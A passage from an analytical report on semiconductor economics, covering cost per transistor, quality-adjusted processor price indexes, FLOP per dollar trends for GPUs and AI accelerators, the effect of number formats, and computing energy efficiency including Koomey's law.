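Or-Bach's company works on an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But foundry customers had been complaining for years. Flamm lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the firms that publicly reported that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the next generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nanometres for five years. Samsung, which sells foundry services, also reported rising costs. In 2015 its director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had increased at 14 nanometres and would continue to do so.

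Published wafer prices allow a rough check. TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000 for each 2nm wafer* puts a 28-nanometre wafer at roughly $3,000 in 2014. A 3-nanometre wafer at $20,000 costs 6.7 times as much. Production of the two generations began about ten years apart. If density doubled every three years over that period, it rose tenfold, and the price per transistor fell by a third, or about 4% a year. For the price to stay flat, density would have had to double only every 3.7 years. Zhang's estimate of more than three years is compatible with either. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real fall would be somewhat larger. We can't tell from the public figures whether the cost was flat or falling slowly, but it was not falling at anything like the old pace of 20% to 30% a year.

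According to Sims, TSMC has publicly responded by citing construction costs to defend the price of its wafers, without disputing the claim about transistors. The consulting firm IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre plant producing 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, some $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre plant.

Intel disputed this, and for years its figures were the main opposing evidence, but they are inconsistent with each other. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020), a revised draft of the 2018 paper, compares the charts Intel showed its investors in 2012 and 2015.

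| Intel generation | First shipped | Yearly fall in cost per transistor, 2012 chart | Yearly fall, 2015 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 2006 | 30% | 16% |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 28% | 18% |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 18% | 14% |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 18% | 13% |
| 14 nm | 2014 | | 19% |
| 10 nm, as planned | 2017 | | 21% |
| 10 nm, at its actual date | 2019 | | 10% |

Intel's 2012 chart shows the decline in cost per transistor slowing after 45 nanometres. Its 2015 chart instead shows slower declines in the past and an acceleration at the end. Flamm suspects that Intel changed its definition of density. Intel seems to have stopped dividing the number of transistors on real chips by the chips' area and started using a theoretical density that ignores the extra space designers need for wiring. The acceleration also depended on 10-nanometre chips arriving on time. They came two years late, which more than halves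 the final annual rate of decline even if Intel's cost projection was right. Intel apparently stopped publishing such claims after September 2017.

Intel and the foundries' customers could still both have been right, because they made chips in very different volumes. Each chip design needs its own set of photomasks, the stencils for its circuit patterns. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001, at 130 nanometres, and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $14 million set adds $140 to the cost of each wafer if the design fills 100,000 wafers, $2,800 if it fills 5,000 and $28,000 if it fills 500. Flamm estimates that processing a 14-nanometre wafer costs about $6,000 to $10,000, so for a small customer the masks can cost more than the processing. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, so it could spread the cost of masks over many more chips. Design costs are spread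 over volume in the same way, and the research firm Gartner estimates that they rose from under $30 million for an advanced chip in 2004 to $270 million in 2014.

The newest claim is that cost per transistor has started to rise. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, describes it as flat or barely improving across several generations, including TSMC's improved 3-nanometre process, and as rising at 2 nanometres and at the 1.6-nanometre process that follows. The worked example above supports a rise if a wafer costs $30,000, but not if it costs $22,000. The press has reported prices of up to $45,000 a wafer for the generation after 2 nanometres, though HWCooling gives that price for the 1.6-nanometre process and TechNode for a 1.4-nanometre one.

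### Two ways to hold quality constant

Cost per transistor does not account for what the transistors can do. Economists have instead tried to measure the price of a chip of constant quality. The two main studies of Intel's desktop processors reach opposite conclusions about the years after 2004.

The traditional method is the matched-model index, which compares the price of the same model at two dates. Since the model does not change, neither does its quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics appears to have used this method for the microprocessor part of its Producer Price Index, the official series. The alternative is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality:

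ln(price) = a + b × quality + δ × (1 in the later period, 0 in the earlier) + error

The coefficient δ is the change in log price between the periods for a chip of given quality. A δ of −0.438, for example, means the quality-adjusted price fell by 35%.

Flamm collected Intel's list prices for trays of 1,000 processors, which the company updated every four to eight weeks. His revised index covers 1996 to 2014 and comes from 162 regressions, one for each pair of successive months with prices. He measures quality by technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores, on-chip memory, memory bandwidth and power draw, and adds a separate constant for each chip architecture, Intel's term for a family of designs.

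| Period | Flamm, hedonic | Flamm, matched-model | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | −72% a year | −64% | −57% |
| 2001–2004 | −50% | −49% | −47% |
| 2004–2006 | −10% | −11% | −25% |
| 2006–2009 | −35% | −32% | −29% |
| 2009–2010 | −13% | −6% | −11% |
| 2010–2014 | −4% | −2% | −4% |

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, also used Intel's list prices, for 2000 to 2013, but measured quality by SPEC scores, which record how fast a processor runs a standard set of programs. Scores were available for 177 models, about half of the total. Their preferred version used only the prices from each model's first four quarters on sale. The next table gives their estimates for each combination of quality measure and price sample.

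| Quality measure and prices used | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, early prices (preferred) | −42% a year | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Technical characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Every method shows chip prices falling by at least 40% a year until 2004. By the end of the period, estimates of the annual decline range from 6% to 42% for the same company's desktop chips.

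### Why the indexes came apart

Intel became less likely to cut a chip's list price soon after launch. Within a year of launch, it had cut the price of every model introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. This undermines a matched-model index. If a chip stays on the list at $200 while a new one that is 30% faster also sells for $200, the index shows no change, although the price of a given speed has fallen by 23%.

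Byrne and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the flat list prices. Intel may have given large buyers bigger discounts as chips aged, so list prices no longer matched what those buyers paid. Or it may have charged the list price, in which case few people would have bought the older chips, and an index that weights every model equally would give them too much weight. In either case, launch prices are more reliable than later list prices.

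Flamm doubts that older chips began to sell at growing hidden discounts. He compared Intel's list prices with internet retailers' prices for 163 models between 2000 and 2010 and found no change in the relationship after 2006. If the discounts had been growing, he argues, some of them should have shown up in retail prices. The test is informative about small buyers but less so about computer makers with private contracts, and the data end just as the gap between the indexes was becoming widest.

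But most of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure quality, not from which prices they use. When Byrne and colleagues measured quality by technical characteristics, restricting the sample to early prices changed the result for 2009–2013 by only two percentage points. When they used SPEC scores, the same restriction changed it by 15 points.

After clock speeds stalled around 2004, Intel improved its processors by other means, such as better-designed cores. The characteristics regression by Byrne and colleagues misses much of this. It implies that the quality of new chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013, which is hard to believe because those chips were scoring higher on standard programs. Flamm's regressions have a related weakness. They give a new architecture that appears only in the later of two months its own constant, which absorbs any improvement in value for money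 and leaves δ unchanged. By the next pair of months, the architecture is on both lists, and only changes in its own list price count. This may be why his hedonic index stays so close to his matched-model index after 2010.

Flamm has a strong objection to using SPEC scores alone. Features such as extra memory affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, and leaving them out can bias δ. In a simulated market where the true fall in price was $10, a regression on speed alone estimated it at $75. He also cites Sawyer and So at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who roughly reproduced the result of Byrne's team. Their statistical tests rejected leaving out the characteristics, and they found far slower price declines once they included them. When Byrne and colleagues included both kinds of variable, the SPEC score was positive and significant in slightly less than half of their regressions.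 That is not surprising, since Flamm shows that a handful of characteristics plus the architecture predict about 99% of the variation in SPEC scores, and a small sample can't reliably separate the effects of two sets of variables that carry nearly the same information.

In most of the preferred index's regressions up to 2003, a chip with a 1% higher SPEC score cost about 1% more. From 2006 on, it cost 2% to 3% more, so the index counted the same gain in speed as two or three times as much quality. This helped keep the index falling at over 40% a year, even though growth in SPEC performance slowed from 41% a year in 2000–2004 to 29% in 2004–2013.

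A cruder calculation avoids this problem. The average list price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year throughout. Combined with those growth rates in performance, this means that the launch price per unit of performance fell by about 37% a year before 2004 and 31% a year after, a much milder slowdown than in the official index.

Prices for other kinds of chip suggest that the slowdown was real. Flamm reports that Korean export prices for DRAM, the main memory of a computer, fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The annual fall in a Japanese index for memory chips slowed from 29% to 14%. For foundry wafers, a quality-adjusted index by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels shows the annual fall shrinking from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010. None of these series uses Intel's list prices, but profit margins may still have affected them, since by 2011 three companies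 sold 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM. The fast estimate is also hard to reconcile with official computer prices, which fell much more slowly than the estimated prices of the processors inside the machines. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Byrne's team acknowledging this as an unsolved puzzle.

On balance, technical progress slowed after 2004, and again in the following decade, when wafer costs rose and new generations arrived late. But the official processor price index barely fell after 2009 more because of Intel's pricing, and a method that could not account for it, than because of slower technical progress.

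### What each series implies for the decline factor

When growth in a series slows, the decline factor is multiplied by the ratio of the series' first growth rate to its last. The table gives this ratio for each series, with price declines converted to continuous rates.

| Series | Early fall | Late fall | Multiplier on the rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel cost per transistor, 2012 chart | 30% a year (2004–2006) | 18% (2010–2012) | 1.8 |
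| Intel cost per transistor, 2015 chart with actual 10 nm date | 16% (2004–2006) | 10% (2014–2019) | 1.7 |
| Memory chips, Japanese index | 29% (2005–2011) | 14% (2011–2016) | 2.3 |
| Processors, official index | 48% (2000–2004) | 6% (2009–2013) | 11 |
| Processors, Flamm | 50% (2001–2004) | 4% (2010–2014) | 19 |
| Processors, Byrne and colleagues | 42% (2000–2004) | 42% (2009–2013) | 1.0 |
| Launch price per unit of SPEC performance | 37% (2000–2004) | 31% (2004–2013) | 1.2 |

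If effort had doubled over these years, research productivity would have halved according to the index by Byrne and colleagues and fallen by a factor of 38 according to Flamm's. These results are too far apart to use either processor index as a measure of research output without making a judgment about Intel's margins and list prices. The cost and memory series are closer together and imply that research productivity fell by roughly twice as much as the rise in effort alone would suggest.

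In Bloom and colleagues' baseline, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. If cost per transistor at first fell at a continuous rate of 23% a year, halving every three years, and finally at the 10% a year in Intel's 2015 figures with the delay, research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. If the final rate was instead the 4% a year from the rough check on TSMC's prices, the factor is about 100. Both calculations compare cost declines after 2014 with effort in 2014, so any later growth in effort would make the factors larger.

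If Shah is right that the cost has been flat since 28 nanometres, the last growth rate is zero and the decline factor has no finite value. If 2-nanometre transistors are more expensive, measured research productivity is negative. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* comes close to this view, describing massive research efforts that yield small gains. Yet customers are still buying the new processes. Creative Strategies explains that a new generation no longer cuts costs automatically, so it now has to be justified by the value of the work its chips do. Cost per transistor doesn't measure that value, because it counts a fast, efficient transistor the same as a slow one.

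## Chip performance and FLOP per dollar

Transistors have hardly become cheaper since about 2012, but chips are still getting faster and computation cheaper. The pace depends heavily on the kind of work. Conventional processors now run a single program a few percent faster each year, while the peak arithmetic speed of AI chips grows by more than a third. Growth rates in this section are compound annual rates unless marked as continuous.

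### Single processors

A chart in John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook is a standard record of processor speed. It plots scores on the SPEC integer benchmark relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University divide the chart into periods.

| Period | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to mid-1980s | 25% | 22% | 3.1 years |
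| Mid-1980s to about 2003 | 52% | 42% | 1.7 years |
| About 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 21% | 3.3 years |
| From 2011 | 12% | 11% | 6.1 years |
| Most recent years | 3–4% | 3–4% | about 20 years |

Hennessy and Patterson attribute the first rate mostly to better technology. They attribute the rise to 52% to better designs, which carried out several instructions from one program at the same time. By 2003, processors were more than 25 times as fast as they would have been if the first rate had continued.

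Hennessy (2020) lists what ended this growth. Power became the main constraint once Dennard scaling failed. Designers were also running out of instructions within one program that a processor could usefully overlap. Splitting a program among several cores helps only up to a limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work can run in parallel on *N* cores and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

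If 90% of a program's work can be split across cores, 64 cores finish it only 8.8 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Engineers disagreed at the time about how sharp the slowdown was. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, reported that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and later put the actual figure closer to 5%. A chart by Chuck Moore of AMD showed single-threaded performance falling. The textbook chart uses each year's highest score, which may partly explain why its figure of 23% is so much higher.

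### Graphics processors

Amdahl's law hardly limits graphics processors (GPUs), because drawing an image means repeating the same calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which also divide easily into independent pieces. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their FLOP per second doubled every 2.31 years, a 90-fold gain over the fifteen years. The fastest single processor gained less than ninefold over the same years, even if the 12% pace lasted until 2021. This comparison somewhat overstates the GPUs' advantage, because Epoch used theoretical peaks rather than measured speeds.

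Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs. They attribute the continued rise in GPU performance to higher clock frequencies, higher power limits and larger dies. Higher power limits and larger dies raise a chip's performance without improving its transistors. FLOP per dollar roughly corrects for die size, because larger chips cost more to make.

Adjusting for price made little difference for ordinary GPUs. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, only slightly more slowly than FLOP per second, so the average chip's price rose by about 2% a year. The adjustment matters more for AI chips. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, performs roughly 200 times as much computation as the P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold. These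 gains correspond to continuous growth rates of 59% a year for performance and 40% for performance per dollar.

### FLOP per dollar from Nordhaus to 2026

According to Epoch's survey of earlier work, a long data series that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001 implies that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.6 years. The research group AI Impacts later estimated that processor price-performance had doubled every 2.3 years since 1940. Some of the gap may come from the unit of measurement, since Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 a doubling time of 1.7 years for instructions and 2.3 years for FLOP.

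Epoch's series for GPUs has gone through several versions. The 2022 paper measured performance in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) and compared several samples. For 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. For the 57 GPUs that offered the most FLOP per dollar in at least one month, it doubled every 2.95 years. Epoch suspected that the faster rate partly reflected researchers buying better GPUs over time, and concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible.

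Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on 47 AI accelerators, which include GPUs and more specialized chips such as Google's TPUs. Where it could, Epoch used the inflation-adjusted launch price, spread over two years of use. For chips available only by rental, it started from Google's cloud price and assumed that 40% of that was profit. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave the figure that Epoch used for the next two years. Epoch priced leading data-centre GPUs at one eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server, which includes the links between chips.

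Epoch's current series, which Somala published in August 2026, has superseded these estimates. It measures the performance per dollar of the chips that buyers bought, not of the chips that manufacturers released. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total peak performance of all chips sold by total spending on them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, uses the result as its headline rate.

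| Published | Sample | Period | Unit of performance | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FLOP/s at 32 bits | 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24–2.72) |
| 2023 | 33 AI accelerators with prices | 2010–2023 | FLOP/s at 32 bits | 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6–2.9) |
| 2024 | Leading AI chips | – | – | 2.6 years (from 30% a year) |
| 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4–2.3) |

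The newest figure, 49% a year, is well above the earlier 30%, but it covers only three years of very uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300). The rate also depends on the fitting method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or 40% a year.

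Fitting the same trend to only the five Nvidia product lines in Epoch's quarterly table gives 48% a year. A shift in spending to Google's and Amazon's chips therefore doesn't explain the rise in the average, even though Epoch counts those chips at a much lower price, close to what the two companies pay their suppliers.

The choice of starting point matters more. In early 2023 the H100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 from 2020. The GB200 then more than doubled the H100's figure. From the A100 in 2020 to the GB200 in 2024, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold, doubling every 2.8 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a similar doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s and describes Blackwell as continuing that pattern. So 49% is the best figure for recent purchases, but it is weak evidence that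 the underlying trend has sped up.

### How much the number format matters

A 4-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just like a 32-bit one. A performance series can hold the number format fixed, or it can follow the lowest-precision format in use and count each switch to lower precision as progress.

In Epoch's 2023 data, AI chips that supported shorter number formats were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit, 13 times as fast in 8-bit and 18 times as fast in 4-bit. The H100 gained even more, about 15-fold at 16 bits and 30-fold at 8 bits. Halving the bits from 32 to 16 accounts for only a factor of about two in the 16-bit gain. Most of the rest comes from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, which Nvidia built for the shorter formats.

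This helps to explain "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a continuous rate of 64% a year. At a fixed precision of 32 bits, performance doubled every 2.3 years, or 30% a year on the same basis. If the H100's 30-fold gain from 8-bit arithmetic is spread over ten years, it adds 34% a year, bringing the total to 64%. The calculation is illustrative, but it shows how one large change in number format can make a decade of progress look twice as fast.

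The rate of performance growth at a fixed number format is uncertain. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance grew 36% a year at 16 bits, with a similar trend at 32 bits. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that the raw number of operations grew only about 20% a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

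Comparisons between number formats can also mislead. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. The 1.8-year estimate was based on nine data points, which Epoch thought were too few. Epoch's 2022 sample of 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures gave a doubling time of 2.3 years, not significantly different from the 32-bit trend.

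Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) fixes the format at 32 bits to keep the unit consistent. But AI chip designers now devote little of the silicon to 32-bit arithmetic. In Epoch's 2023 data, the best chip by 32-bit FLOP per dollar was the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, an AMD graphics card for gamers. The H100, the chip AI companies were competing to buy, was slower at 32-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's L40. A 32-bit series therefore understates progress in the arithmetic that AI developers use.

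As a compromise, Epoch's 2026 series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Both come to about 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second, so switching between these formats doesn't change measured performance. Adopting tensor cores still counts as progress in this unit, as it should, because it was an improvement in design.

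A series that follows the lowest-precision number format will probably slow down, because AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. If 2-bit arithmetic did become practical, it would add roughly one more doubling. A series of peak figures also records the whole gain from a new format on the day the chip appears, although in past cycles, according to Epoch AI, widespread adoption took three to four years.

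### The gain from H100 to B200

Nvidia's main Blackwell chip, the B200, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. An H100 performs 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, the shortest format in Epoch's figures for it, so moving from an H100 at 8 bits to a B200 at 4 bits gives 4.5 times the peak performance. Chip performance is density × chip area × operations per transistor, and the effect of the format change can be separated out within operations per transistor.

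| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Chip area (two dies instead of one, assuming equal size) | 2.0 |
| Density and design together, at 8 bits | 1.14 |
| Number format (8 bits to 4 bits) | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 |

Density and design together contributed only 14%. Separating them requires a transistor count for each chip, but the larger the gain from density, the smaller the contribution from design. If density rose by 14%, 8-bit performance per transistor stayed the same, whereas if it rose by 30%, performance per transistor fell by 13%, perhaps because Nvidia used some transistors for other things, such as 4-bit arithmetic and communication between the two dies.

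Tom's Hardware made much the same point about area when it suggested comparing the B200 with the H100 NVL, which pairs two H100 cards. That comparison removes most of the gain at a fixed format.

### Price and production cost

If a B200 is mostly two dies in one package, it should cost about twice as much to make as an H100. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James who estimated that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a slightly higher cost for the B200 and estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the chip at about 80%. That implies a price of around $32,000, slightly more than the $30,000 that Epoch uses for an H100 in 2023.

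Buyers therefore got about 2.1 times as much 8-bit performance per dollar. However, performance per dollar of production cost rose by only 17% according to the Raymond James estimates, or 10% using Epoch's cost for the B200. The rest of the buyers' gain came from a lower markup.

The estimate for the H100 is the weakest part of this calculation. SemiAnalysis put the chip's gross margin at over 85%, so at a price of $30,000 it would cost up to $4,500 to produce. At $4,500, performance per dollar of production cost would have risen by 60%, and the lower markup would account for a further third. Even then, a series based on prices would substantially overstate the fall in production costs.

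Production costs also help explain why computation kept getting cheaper when transistors did not. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, which hold the transistors that do the arithmetic, make up only 13% to 14% of component spending on AI chips. Memory made up 63% by late 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. At an 80% margin, the logic dies account for less than 3% of the price of an Nvidia chip. If transistors became 25% more expensive, as they would at the higher reported price for 2-nanometre wafers, the production cost of a chip with the same number of transistors would rise by about 3%.

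These costs cover only the chip and the parts mounted with it. Epoch AI leaves out servers, networking, cooling and buildings. It also leaves out development, and Huang has said that Nvidia spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs. The gross margin has to pay for that development, so it isn't all profit.

The difference between price and cost also distorts comparisons between companies. In Epoch's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But Google pays only its manufacturing partners' margins on the TPU, while a GB300 buyer also pays Nvidia's. If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is also about 80%, the GB300 offers twice as much performance per dollar of production cost as the TPU does per dollar that Google pays.

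### What peak FLOP leaves out

Peak FLOP per second is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for data. Epoch's 2023 paper cites actual rates of 5% to 20% of peak for common supercomputing work and 20% to 70% for AI training.

Memory is a common reason for the shortfall. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so with 8-bit numbers it has to perform 600 operations on every byte it reads to reach its peak speed. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip reads every parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations per byte, or 0.3% of peak. Serving several hundred users at once raises the share, because the chip then has to read each parameter only once for all of them.

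Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the 2023 data, bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for FLOP per second. At those rates, arithmetic speed improves 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth only 5-fold. Shorter number formats ease the problem because each number takes up fewer bytes. Nvidia's B200 has a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second, 2.4 times the H100's, which is a slightly larger gain than in 8-bit arithmetic. Fast memory is also the most expensive part of the chip, so a large share of the chip's production cost goes to memory performance, which peak FLOP doesn't measure.

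Large models also run on many chips, which have to exchange results. PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, went from 32 to 128 billion bytes per second between 2011 and 2023, doubling only every six years. Nvidia's NVLink reached 900 billion bytes per second on the H100. Two chips with the same peak computing speed can therefore perform very differently in a large cluster.

Better memory and links between chips can make recent progress faster than the growth in peak FLOP. In SemiAnalysis's tests of language model speed, racks of 72 linked GB300 chips performed up to 65 times as well as H100s when both used 8-bit precision, and up to 100 times as well when the GB300s used 4-bit precision. These are the most favourable results, but they far exceed any difference in peak arithmetic per chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which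 is running AI systems that work through tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak performance therefore supported about 77% more agentic inference than a year earlier.

For a given workload, useful FLOP per dollar is peak FLOP per dollar multiplied by the share of peak achieved. If the share rises from 20% to 40% over five years, useful FLOP per dollar grows by an extra 15% a year. The share can't exceed 100%, so this extra growth can't continue for long. But over the few years that the 2026 series covers, a change in the share could matter as much as the choice between growth rates of 30% and 49% a year.

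### Composite figures of merit

Since no one of these measures covers everything, some engineers have multiplied several together. The engineer Tsugio Makimoto's figure of merit is

Makimoto's figure = million instructions per second ÷ (size × cost × power)

Sun, Narayana and colleagues (2016), in *Moore's Law in CLEAR Light*, proposed a more elaborate version:

CLEAR = capability ÷ (latency × energy × amount × resistance)

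For a whole computer, capability is the number of bits it handles per second, latency is delay, amount is physical volume, and resistance stands for economic factors such as unit cost. The paper plots CLEAR for machines from 1946 to 2015 and finds that it doubled every 12 months throughout, from vacuum tubes to multi-core chips. It argues that optical components could continue the trend after electronic ones fall behind it.

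CLEAR's steady trend over seven decades is weak evidence of a law, because its inventors chose its factors after seeing where simpler measures had departed from a steady trend. They estimate resistance from a model of how costs fall with experience, so part of the smoothness may come from the model. They also let users give any factor a larger exponent, such as squaring energy where power is scarce, which changes the growth rate calculated for the same machines.

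The growth rate of a product of several factors is also hard to interpret, because it is the sum of the factors' growth rates. Suppose speed rises by 30% a year while size, cost and power each fall by 13%, all as continuous rates. Makimoto's figure then doubles every year, but speed per dollar, which is what matters to a buyer with a fixed budget, doubles only every 1.6 years. The figure also falls as computers are added. Two identical computers have twice the speed of one, but also twice the size, cost and power, so their combined figure is a quarter of the figure for one.

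Adding costs in dollars avoids these problems. A B200 that costs $32,000 and lasts four years costs $8,000 a year. With its share of the server and cooling, it draws about 1.7 kilowatts, which adds roughly $1,200 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the power would cut the total by about 6%, but it would double the score in Makimoto's formula.

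## FLOP per watt

FLOP per watt, which equals FLOP per joule, depends only on how much energy an operation takes, not on the chip's price or size. Growth rates in this section are compound annual rates unless marked as continuous.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Every transistor gate and every wire on a chip has a capacitance. To change a 0 to a 1, the chip fills that capacitance with charge from the power supply, and when the value changes back, the stored energy turns into heat. The power this takes is

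switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Activity is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average clock cycle, typically about 10%. Doubling the clock speed doubles both the power used and the work done, so energy per operation depends on the capacitance and the square of the voltage.

The end of Dennard scaling hurt efficiency so much because the energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. A generation that divides all lengths by 1.4 cuts this energy by a factor of 2.8 if voltage falls by the same factor as length, but by only 1.4 if voltage stays constant. With a new generation every two years, smaller transistors alone would double efficiency every 1.3 years if voltage kept falling and every four years if it stayed constant.

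Wires benefit less from shrinking than transistors do. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on their thickness, and industry roadmaps put it at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half of switching power, and think the share has grown since. They list typical energy figures, given here in femtojoules (10^−15 joules).

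| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. An H100 running at peak speed uses roughly 700 femtojoules per 16-bit FLOP, and even then the arithmetic probably takes only about a fifth of that energy.

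The remaining loss is leakage through transistors that are off. It rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres, and roadmaps from the early 2000s projected that it would exceed switching power within the decade. It did not, partly because manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon and shuts off the current more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older kind would leak 520 watts, compared with the 700 watts an H100 draws in total, while 80 billion low-leakage FinFETs would leak a hundredth of a watt. Leakage now matters mainly because it discourages designers from lowering the voltage.

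### Koomey's law and its revision

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compiled the longest record of energy efficiency. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They took most of the performance figures from Nordhaus and combined them with power measurements for whole computers, including disks and losses in the power supply. The machines range from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer of 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009.

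Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, a trend now called Koomey's law. For PCs alone, the doubling time from 1975 was 1.52 years. Between 1946 and 1958, before the integrated circuit existed, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years as engineers built smaller vacuum tubes that needed less current.

A straight line fitted to 63 years of data covers about 40 doublings, so a slowdown in the last nine years hardly changes its slope. Koomey writes in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not looked closely at the years after 2000. When he did, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years in the same data. He and Sam Naffziger of AMD published the revision in the magazine Electronic Design in 2016, along with new AMD data for 2008 to 2016 that matched the slower trend almost exactly. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 80-fold at the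 old rate and about 14-fold at the new one.

In the original data, only four years after 2000 have more than a few machines, and machines from the same year differ in efficiency by a factor of two or three. The AMD figures are the company's own reports on its products. But supercomputer data support the slower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites figures for the most efficient machines on the Top500 list, which rose from 4.5 billion FLOP per second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, again a doubling every 2.6 years. That is also roughly what the switching formula suggests. It is slower than the 1.3 years of ideal scaling, but faster than the four years from smaller transistors at constant voltage, because designers found other savings.

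### Peak output and typical use

Koomey's series measures the efficiency of computers at peak output, which few computers sustain for long. A laptop runs at its peak for perhaps 1% to 2% of the time. Koomey and Naffziger therefore proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, which divides an index of a computer's maximum speed by an index of the electricity it uses over a year, most of which it uses while idle.

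By this measure, the efficiency of AMD's laptops doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016. For servers tested with the SPECpower benchmark from 2009 to 2016, efficiency doubled every 2.9 years at peak output and every 1.7 years in typical use. Typical-use efficiency here is peak speed divided by the power drawn at 10% load.

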